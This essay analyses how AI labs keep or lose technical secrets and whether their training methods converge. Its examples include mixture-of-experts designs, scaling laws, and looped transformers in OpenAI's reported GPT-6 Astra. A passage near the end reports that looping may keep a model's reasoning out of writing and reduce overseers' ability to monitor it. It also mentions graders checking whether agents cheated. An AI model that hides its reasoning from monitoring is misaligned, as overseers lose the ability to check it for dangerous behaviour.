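Joshua Achiam joined OpenAI as an intern in 2017 and was its chief futurist from February to July 2026, according to Forbes' *Bivši futurista OpenAI-ja upozorava na AI sisteme*. In a talk released on 13 November, he said that secrecy would become a less effective defence. HeadTopics' *AI時代は「技術を隠す」戦略が通用しない？*, the Japanese column that reports this, explains that it might happen because a company could use AI to discover a hidden technique itself instead of stealing it.

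The argument is that a competent team could eventually find most techniques for itself, but this takes a long time, mainly because each attempt needs skilled people. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little help, make attempts cheaper and faster. Rivals can therefore rediscover a technique sooner, which makes the inventor's secret worth less. The law may also protect fewer secrets. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* (2026), the trade-secrets lawyer John Marsh expects that AI will cause more information to count as too easy to obtain to deserve protection.

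The argument holds only if the rival has good agents and enough chips to test their ideas. Knowing what to look for also helps. Competitors got a clue from the release of o1, but they may not get one from a technique that only makes training cheaper.

In a Redwood Research essay, Buck Shlegeris and his co-author Anders expect the leading AI company to become more secretive. If one lab's AI sped up its research enough to put it securely ahead, the lab would be under less competitive pressure to release models, and rivals would see less evidence of what is possible. It could use its best models internally and sell weaker ones. It might also sell finished applications, which have higher profit margins and make it harder for users to see what the model is doing. Buck and Anders also think that gossip might dry up during very rapid progress.

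The predictions concern different routes, so both could be right. Suppose a rival rediscovers a given technique at a rate of $a$ per year and hears about it through leaks at a rate of $b$ per year. If those rates stay constant, the technique stays secret for an average of

$$L = \frac{1}{a + b} \text{ years}$$

Faster rediscovery raises $a$, and less gossip lowers $b$. The figures in this table are invented to show how the two effects interact.

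| Scenario | $a$ | $b$ | Average life of a secret | Leader's new techniques per year | Secret techniques at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 1 | 8 months | 4 | 2.7 |
| Rediscovery is four times as fast | 2 | 1 | 4 months | 4 | 1.3 |
| Leaks fall by three-quarters | 0.5 | 0.25 | 16 months | 4 | 5.3 |
| Both, and the leader also finds techniques four times as fast | 2 | 0.25 | 5.3 months | 16 | 7.1 |

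In the last row, each secret lasts a shorter time than at the start, as Achiam's prediction implies, but the leader has nearly three times as many secrets. The calculation ignores techniques that the rival finds first, which would offset some of the leader's gain. Still, a short delay could become more important. Buck and Anders similarly argue that if progress speeds up, a two-month lead could give insiders far more information than it does now.

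### When agents hold the know-how

Automated research would also change where a lab's know-how is stored. If agents run the experiments, the record of failures is in logs on the lab's servers instead of in researchers' memories. A rival can't hire an agent away from its owner. The lab can monitor everything its agents write and erase their memories, neither of which it can do to staff. The lab may also need fewer people who understand the whole recipe, so fewer could take it with them if they left.

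But logs turn skills that a team once had only from experience into text, and someone who steals that text may get a record of years of failures at once. The RAND team also warns that internal AI tools with broad access may show people information from compartments they aren't allowed to enter.

A lab also has to decide whether to train its agents on its own secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend controlling such training from level 2 upwards. Agents that aren't trained on the lab's private methods will be less useful for its research, but training them on those methods puts some of the lab's know-how in the model's weights. Weights are easier to guard than people because a lab can keep them on a few servers. But the lab may also want to sell access to the model, and customers could then try to extract the secrets.

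AI agents might reduce the duplicated work that results from keeping research teams in separate compartments. An agent that could read every team's results could warn a researcher that an idea had already failed on another team, without revealing who had tried it or how. However, anyone who gained control of that agent could read all the teams' results.

AI models may let departing employees pass on more than before. A Mondaq article argues that a former employee can describe a system's design, data and failures to a model and have it "regenerate a working approximation", even without taking any files. The article doesn't test this claim. The claim is more plausible for ordinary business software than for a frontier training run, where small unwritten details can decide whether the run succeeds.

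### Can agents rediscover a hidden technique?

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) reports one of the closest tests of Achiam's prediction. Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from unpublished work and gave them to agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. When the team repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

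Two cases are limited evidence, and labs have since released stronger models. A rival could also run hundreds of agents and would need only one of them to succeed. But someone would have to recognise the success among the failures, which takes research taste that is hard to automate. For now, these results count against the idea that agents can reliably find hidden techniques by themselves.

Agents seem better at rebuilding a method that someone has described. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Faraday to do this. They created 310 tasks from 100 well-known papers. Each task gave the agent a paper with one results figure removed, and the agent had to run an experiment to reproduce that figure. It had internet access, one hour and a seventh of an advanced Nvidia chip. When the original experiment was too large, it had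 to design a smaller one that still tested the paper's claim.

Another AI model scored each attempt on five criteria, including whether the experiment tested what the paper described and whether the agent had cheated. To check these scores, the team paid 20 PhD holders and PhD students to rank some of the attempts.

Faraday has only 27 billion parameters, but it directs a much larger coding agent from OpenAI. After training on 242 machine learning tasks, it beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's agent working alone on 73% of tasks of that kind. It also beat them on 60% of tasks that applied AI to other sciences, which it had not trained on. On those, it scored on average 6% higher than Claude and 8% higher than OpenAI's agent. Falck and colleagues trained it with a version of DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm, starting from one of Alibaba's open-weight models.

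The experiment tests whether an agent can work out what a paper leaves out, as ByteDance and Tsinghua had to do with DeepSeek's recipe. It doesn't test whether an agent can rediscover a technique, because Faraday could read how the method worked. The papers were also well known, so the models may have learned about them in pretraining, and an hour on part of one chip is far smaller in scale than a frontier training run. If agents can also fill such gaps in larger projects, a partial paper or a leaked sentence will be more useful to a rival. Secrecy could then protect labs less, as Achiam predicts, even if agents never become good at finding techniques without a hint.

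Anecdotes from the labs are more dramatic. An OpenAI co-founder told Prabhune, the editor of The Scientist, that an unreleased model took a few hours to almost completely replicate graduate students' work on a set of data they had studied for three years. The co-founder has an interest in making the model sound impressive. The model also had the students' data, whereas a lab trying to rediscover a competitor's technique would have to run the experiments itself.

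### Are the leading labs becoming more opaque?

Shlegeris's prediction depends on a lab's AI making a real difference to its research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure, and it benefits from seeming to have capable research agents. The figure measures how the company divides its work, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't measure how much faster the company finds techniques or how long they stay secret.

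It does suggest that AI agents are producing more of Anthropic's know-how. But people still led or shared most of the work, so many employees knew things they could tell a competitor.

So far, automation has not stopped labs from revealing what their models can do. Anthropic itself published the 26% figure, and Buck and Anders note that it released test results for its Mythos model a month after it began using the model internally, although it was not then planning a public release. Competitors could learn from those results that such performance was possible, but not how to achieve it. California law requires companies to report to the state every three months on the risks of models they use internally. A lab can comply with the law without disclosing a training technique, so stronger transparency laws could keep the public informed about capabilities while the methods remained secret.

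## Whether labs converge on the same methods

A lab gains little from keeping a technique secret if its competitors discover it independently. Labs can also share a general approach but differ in the details, so it helps to look for convergence at three levels.

- The broad approach is the overall plan, such as pretraining a transformer on text and then using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
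- A specific technique is one way of carrying out part of the plan, such as DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm.
- The full recipe includes every choice that went into the model.

After o1, the leading labs all adopted the same broad approach to reasoning. They may still use different algorithms, since outside researchers got good results with both GRPO and the older PPO. Their full training recipes almost certainly differ. Suppose a recipe consists of 30 independent decisions, and two labs have a 90% chance of agreeing on each. They will agree on 27 decisions on average, but the chance that they agree on all 30 is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%.

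### Why methods become alike

Researchers at different labs studied the same papers, and many have worked together or bought data from the same vendors. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983) that shared training of this kind makes organisations in the same field resemble each other. They also argued that when managers can't tell which methods work, they copy an organisation that seems successful, whether or not the copied practice caused its success.

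Ilya Sutskever's account of 2020 to 2025 fits this theory. He told Patel that companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk investment. A company that bought more data and computing power knew it would get something, whereas a research team might find nothing. If he is right, labs converged on scaling partly because managers could defend it, so their agreement doesn't prove that scaling was the best use of the money.

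Using the same chips and tests also leads labs to similar methods. Most labs train on Nvidia chips, which are very fast at multiplying large grids of numbers. Transformers suit these chips because they process all the words of a training text at once, while older recurrent networks had to process them in order. Even a clever design is unlikely to spread if it runs slowly on the available chips. Labs also compare their models on many of the same public tests, and tend to keep the methods that raise their scores.

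Labs may also make the same discovery without copying anyone. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that a discovery becomes very likely once the necessary knowledge exists. Robert Merton later added that many discoveries that appear to have been made only once would have been made again if other scientists hadn't stopped work when they heard the news.

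A simple calculation shows why this might be common in AI. If five labs work on a problem and each independently has a 30% chance of solving it within a year, the chance that at least two succeed is

$$1 - 0.7^5 - 5 \times 0.3 \times 0.7^4 \approx 47\%$$

The chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, so a solution would have more than one inventor over half the time. Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's probably exaggerate how often this happens, because they count loosely similar ideas as the same discovery. But Cottier's estimate that another developer would have found something like GPT-3 within about six months also suggests that multiple discovery is common in AI.

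### Why they stay different

The economist Brian Arthur explained in 1989 how an early choice can become too hard to reverse. If a technology improves as more people use it, a small early lead can grow until everyone uses it, even if an alternative would have been better in the long run. Across the industry, this favours convergence. Engineers have spent years tuning software and chips for transformers, so a new kind of network has to compete with transformers that already benefit from that work.

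Differences between labs' methods tend to persist because each lab's code, data and staff skills suit its earlier choices, and a new method has to be good enough to justify replacing them. Two labs that chose different methods in 2022 may therefore both be right to keep those methods.

Labs also face different constraints. Google trains Gemini on chips it designed itself. DeepSeek trained V3 on an Nvidia chip made for China, with connections slowed to comply with American export rules, so its engineers worked hard to reduce the delays when chips exchange data. Some companies have private data that no competitor can buy. A developer that wants its model to run on a laptop cares more about memory than one that runs its models only in data centres. Two teams with the same evidence may also choose different methods because their leaders have different research taste.

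### What open-weight models have in common

Open-weight models provide direct evidence about techniques, because their architectures are visible. Most large ones now use a mixture of experts. In this design, most layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token, whereas an ordinary transformer uses all of its layers' weights for every token. This lets the model store more information without doing more computation per token. Google researchers, including Noam Shazeer, published a version of this design in 2017.

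The models differ more in their attention, the part of the transformer that relates each token to earlier ones. The model stores numbers called keys and values for every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory when the text is long. Grouped-query attention saves memory by sharing keys and values between several comparisons, while latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, compresses the keys and values.

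The table compares six models. The figures for GLM-5.2 and Inkling come from the notes of Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, and the rest come from the developers' reports. A shared expert is one that processes every token.

| Model | Release | Parameters, total | Parameters used per token | Experts used per token | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | Latent |
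| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | 235 billion | 22 billion | 8 of 128 | Grouped-query |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 8 of 384, plus 1 shared | Latent |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4 of 128 | Grouped-query, with a short window in every other layer |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | Latent, limited to selected earlier tokens |
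| Thinking Machines, Inkling | July 2026 | 975 billion | 41 billion | 6 of 256, plus 2 shared | A mixture of local and global layers |

All six use a mixture of experts, and each uses between about 3% and 9% of its parameters for any one token. GLM-5.2 and Inkling also both have 256 experts to choose from and represent each token inside the network with 6,144 numbers. The two teams could easily have chosen these settings independently, because both numbers are multiples of a large power of two, which suits the chips, but one team may have copied the other.

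Labs have also been moving towards a new optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's weights during training). For years nearly everyone used Adam or a close variant, which sets the step size separately for each weight. In late 2024 Keller Jordan and others published Muon, which adjusts a whole grid of weights together, after testing it on small models. Moonshot then adapted it for Kimi K2, and Z.ai used it for its GLM models, while DeepSeek had trained V3 with a variant of Adam. Outsiders can't tell from finished weights which optimiser produced them, so this comparison covers only developers that disclose it.

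The clearest evidence of copying comes from a later Z.ai model. Raschka, in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*, describes 34 layers that use a form of attention Moonshot developed and 11 that use DeepSeek's. The path that carries information between layers follows the design of DeepSeek V4. Z.ai could have learned these techniques from published work.

### Do open models tell us about closed ones?

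If open-weight developers copy each other, their models may make the methods of labs in general look more similar than they are. Outsiders can't see most of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do, and these labs might use quite different methods.

Copying weakens the evidence in the table. Moonshot based Kimi K2's architecture on DeepSeek V3, and Z.ai took GLM-5.2's attention from DeepSeek, so the six models represent perhaps four separate choices. If each team had been equally likely to choose a mixture of experts or an ordinary transformer, the chance of all six independently choosing a mixture of experts would be 1 in 64. For four teams, it would be 1 in 16. Even those four choices weren't fully independent, because the teams had read the same papers.

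The gpt-oss models offer a rare look at a closed lab's design. They were the first language models OpenAI had released with open weights since GPT-2, and most of their main components were already known outside the lab. In every other layer, each token can attend only to the nearest 128 tokens. GPT-3 used a similar pattern, which suggests that OpenAI kept an early design choice for five years. OpenAI also said it trained the models with reinforcement learning methods similar to those behind o3, a successor to o1, but it did not publish the data or most of the recipe.

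This shows that OpenAI used the same broad approach and several of the same techniques as its open-weight competitors. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's flagship models, because a company protecting its secrets would probably build an open model mainly from techniques that others already knew.

Inkling, from Thinking Machines, also offers an indirect view of OpenAI's methods, because Mira Murati and several of her co-founders came from OpenAI. The model has the usual broad design, but Raschka says he has seen some of its details less often, including small filters in every layer that mix each token with its neighbours, and a learned way of representing the distance between tokens. The founders may have brought these preferences from OpenAI or developed them after they left.

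If closed labs had converged on methods that outsiders don't know, their staff should share many secrets that have never become public. Buck and Anders believe there are relatively few such secrets. They also doubt that closed labs have much "secret sauce", since open-weight models are not far behind despite having less computing power and worse data. But they note that distillation probably helped the open-weight models, so the algorithms used to train them may be further behind than their scores suggest. The objection is fair about specific techniques and recipes, but the evidence from gpt-oss makes it less convincing about the broad approach.

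### Who knew about the Chinchilla laws?

One possible case of hidden convergence is the claim by Buck and Anders that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla scaling laws when DeepMind published them in March 2022. These laws describe how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text. DeepMind fitted the model's prediction error, or loss, with the formula

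$$L(N, D) = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The first term is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. The second is the error added by having too small a model, and the third is the error added by having too little text.

For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the second term is about 0.05 and the third about 0.25, so the shortage of text added much more to its loss than its limited size did. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the terms are about 0.08 and 0.16. With about the same amount of computation, Chinchilla's total loss is 1.94, compared with 1.99 for Gopher.

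In 2020, OpenAI had recommended that a lab with ten times as much computing power train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind recommended increasing both by about 3.2 times. DeepMind attributed part of the disagreement to OpenAI's use of the same learning rate schedule for training runs of different lengths, which distorted the comparison between them.

Another lab could have found this mistake by repeating the experiments with a schedule suited to each run. Anthropic was especially well placed to do so, since Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study, was one of its founders. The claim is therefore plausible, but Buck and Anders give no source for it.

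Published models provide little evidence of convergence. GPT-3 had about 1.7 training tokens per parameter, and DeepMind's Chinchilla had 20. In December 2021 Anthropic described a 52-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens, or about 7.7 per parameter. That ratio is closer to DeepMind's recommendation than GPT-3's was, but still far below it, and Anthropic could have had other reasons for the increase, such as wanting a smaller model that was cheaper to run.

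If the claim is true, three labs knew the same technique, and outsiders learned it only when DeepMind published. The paper would then have helped smaller developers more than the two competitors DeepMind presumably worried about most.

### Recurrent depth and GPT-6 Astra

Recurrent depth is a more recent case, and any convergence on it can be observed as it happens. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, sends each token through some of its layers more than once. Around 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI had used the technique in GPT-6 Astra, which the company released two days after the report.

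Looping gives the model more steps of computation without more weights. If there are $b$ layers before the loop, $m$ layers inside it and $a$ layers after it, and the model goes round the loop $k$ times, each token passes through

$$b + mk + a$$

layers. The idea was public long before Astra. Google researchers and academic colleagues published the Universal Transformer in 2018, and several groups returned to the idea in 2025. ByteDance described its looped Ouro models that October, and Nanbeige 4.2, an open-weight model with a simpler loop, came out in July 2026.

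Raschka gives the layer counts for five open designs, including two from November 2026.

| Model | Separate layers | Calculation | Layers each token passes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 48 × 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige 4.2 3B | 22 | 22 × 2 | 44 |
| Dory1.0 4B | 36 | 8 + 20 × 2 + 8 | 56 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 24 | 6 + 12 × 3 + 6 | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 | 78 | 26 + 28 × 2 + 24 | 106 |

These developers have converged on a technique but use it differently. Two repeat all the layers and three repeat only the middle ones. The number of passes ranges from two to four. Ouro's developers trained the model to detect when it could stop early, while Nanbeige's developers fixed the number of passes at two because a third brought little benefit and made training slower and less stable.

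OpenAI has been less clear about whether Astra belongs on this list. Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (2026) treats the use of looping as established. It reports that OpenAI researchers, including chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, criticised The Information for causing undue alarm and said the company had limited its use of the technique. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) notes that OpenAI disputes the report. The dispute seems to be at least partly about whether the technique made Astra's reasoning harder to read.

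Pachocki said that the depth of computation in Astra was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka points out that this would fit either a looped model or an ordinary one with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4. In the week after the release, he thought it highly likely that Astra used looping, though OpenAI had not confirmed it. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

### How much looping is worth

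Raschka expects that better training recipes and data account for most of Astra's improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* likewise credits years of research and investment in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

Looping mainly saves memory. Nanbeige's 22 layers need about half as much storage as 44 separate layers would, but running a token through them twice takes as much computation as running it through all 44. The model also must store separate keys and values for each pass. A fair comparison therefore has to give the looped and ordinary models the same resources.

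*SMELT*, a September 2026 paper that Raschka describes, compared looped and non-looped models matched on computation per token, total size and memory for keys and values. It estimated that looping cut the computing power needed for training by 6.8% to 18%, a compute multiplier of about 1.07 to 1.22. Kahn writes that studies have found savings of 50% to 90%, which would mean a multiplier of 2 to 10, but he doesn't name the studies. *SMELT*'s smaller figures are more convincing because its comparison controls for more. But OpenAI may have a better version of looping than anyone has published.

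Earlier experiments also show why labs might have disagreed about the idea. In the 2025 paper *Mixture-of-Recursions*, ordinary transformers did better than looped ones at the smallest size tested, 135 million parameters, but the looped models caught up and often did better at larger sizes. A lab that tried looping only on very small models could have reasonably abandoned it. In another 2025 paper, looping helped with multi-step maths problems but did not increase how many facts a model could store, so its value also depends on what a lab wants its model to do.

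### Are rivals following?

Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November, about 11 weeks after the report on Astra. According to *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026), looping lets the model reason more per token and reach the right answer in fewer tokens. Three days later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.4, its first looped model. Z.ai explained that looping creates "a deeper network without increasing the parameter count" (quoted in Willison, *GLM-5.4*, 2026).

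The timing alone doesn't show that either company was following OpenAI. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training a new model takes three months, so they may well have started before September. They could also have learned the method from ByteDance or Nanbeige. Z.ai could have moved faster by adapting an existing model. GLM-5.4 has 78 separate layers, the same number as GLM-5.2, and is almost the same size, but this doesn't prove that Z.ai reused the older model's weights.

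It is also too early to say how much looping helped them. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Mini matched the overall score of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B with about 2.8 times less computation. But much of the saving may come from its mixture-of-experts design, which uses only 5.4 billion parameters per token, against 27 billion for Qwen. Inkling 2 Mini also wrote about 38% more tokens than Qwen for the same score. This doesn't contradict Thinking Machines' claim, because the same model without the loop might have written even more.

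There is less evidence for GLM-5.4. Z.ai claimed that the model's intelligence was comparable to that of models three or four times its size but published no benchmark scores for it (Maier, 2026, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*).

The more important test is whether OpenAI's closest rivals adopt looping. Outsiders may not notice if they do, because Anthropic, Google and xAI disclose very little about their architectures. One of them could have used it before OpenAI did.

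Closed labs have an extra commercial reason to be interested in looping. A model that does more of its reasoning inside the network may write less of it down, which Kahn notes can make the model harder for competitors to distil. Less written reasoning may also make the model harder to supervise, since labs read that reasoning to check for dangerous behaviour. A column in Mint reports that OpenAI acknowledged its ability to monitor Astra had decreased. Raschka doubts that looping was an important cause, because a more capable model tends to make fewer mistakes and so writes shorter reasoning anyway.

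Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler wrote that, if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. A competitor that shares this concern might reject looping even if it is efficient. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, warned Pachocki that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning. Such a standard could make labs' methods more alike by ruling out some designs.

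### What researchers expect

Raschka wrote that Astra, and probably any language model in the foreseeable future, would still be a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. He also expects developers to put more effort into training models to operate ordinary computer programs.

Sutskever told Patel in the November 2025 interview that pretrained models are so alike because labs train them on much the same data, and that differences begin to appear in reinforcement learning. He also predicted that companies' strategies would converge as AI became more powerful, but he was talking mainly about cooperation and safety, not training techniques.

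Ilya Sutskever expected more variety in techniques. He argued that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything, so the field was returning to an "age of research" in which people try many ideas. His main concern was that models generalise much worse than people. A gifted student may become good at programming after 100 hours of practice, while a model trained on every available competition problem can still make basic mistakes in ordinary work. His company, Safe Superintelligence, was pursuing a different technical approach to this problem, though it had not released a model.

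Sutskever also disagreed with DeepSeek about value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well an attempt is going, so a model can learn from a bad decision without waiting for the final result. When Patel mentioned DeepSeek's view that value functions are hard to learn for long chains of reasoning, Sutskever called it a "lack of faith in deep learning" and predicted that labs would use them if they weren't already. He thought value functions would make training more efficient, but that labs could get the same results more slowly without them.

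Yann LeCun, who led Meta's fundamental AI research for years, has moved further from the common approach. He left Meta in late 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict an abstract representation of how a situation will develop instead of predicting the next word. Sutskever and LeCun both knew how a leading lab trained its language models when they left, so their different choices come from research taste more than from a lack of information.
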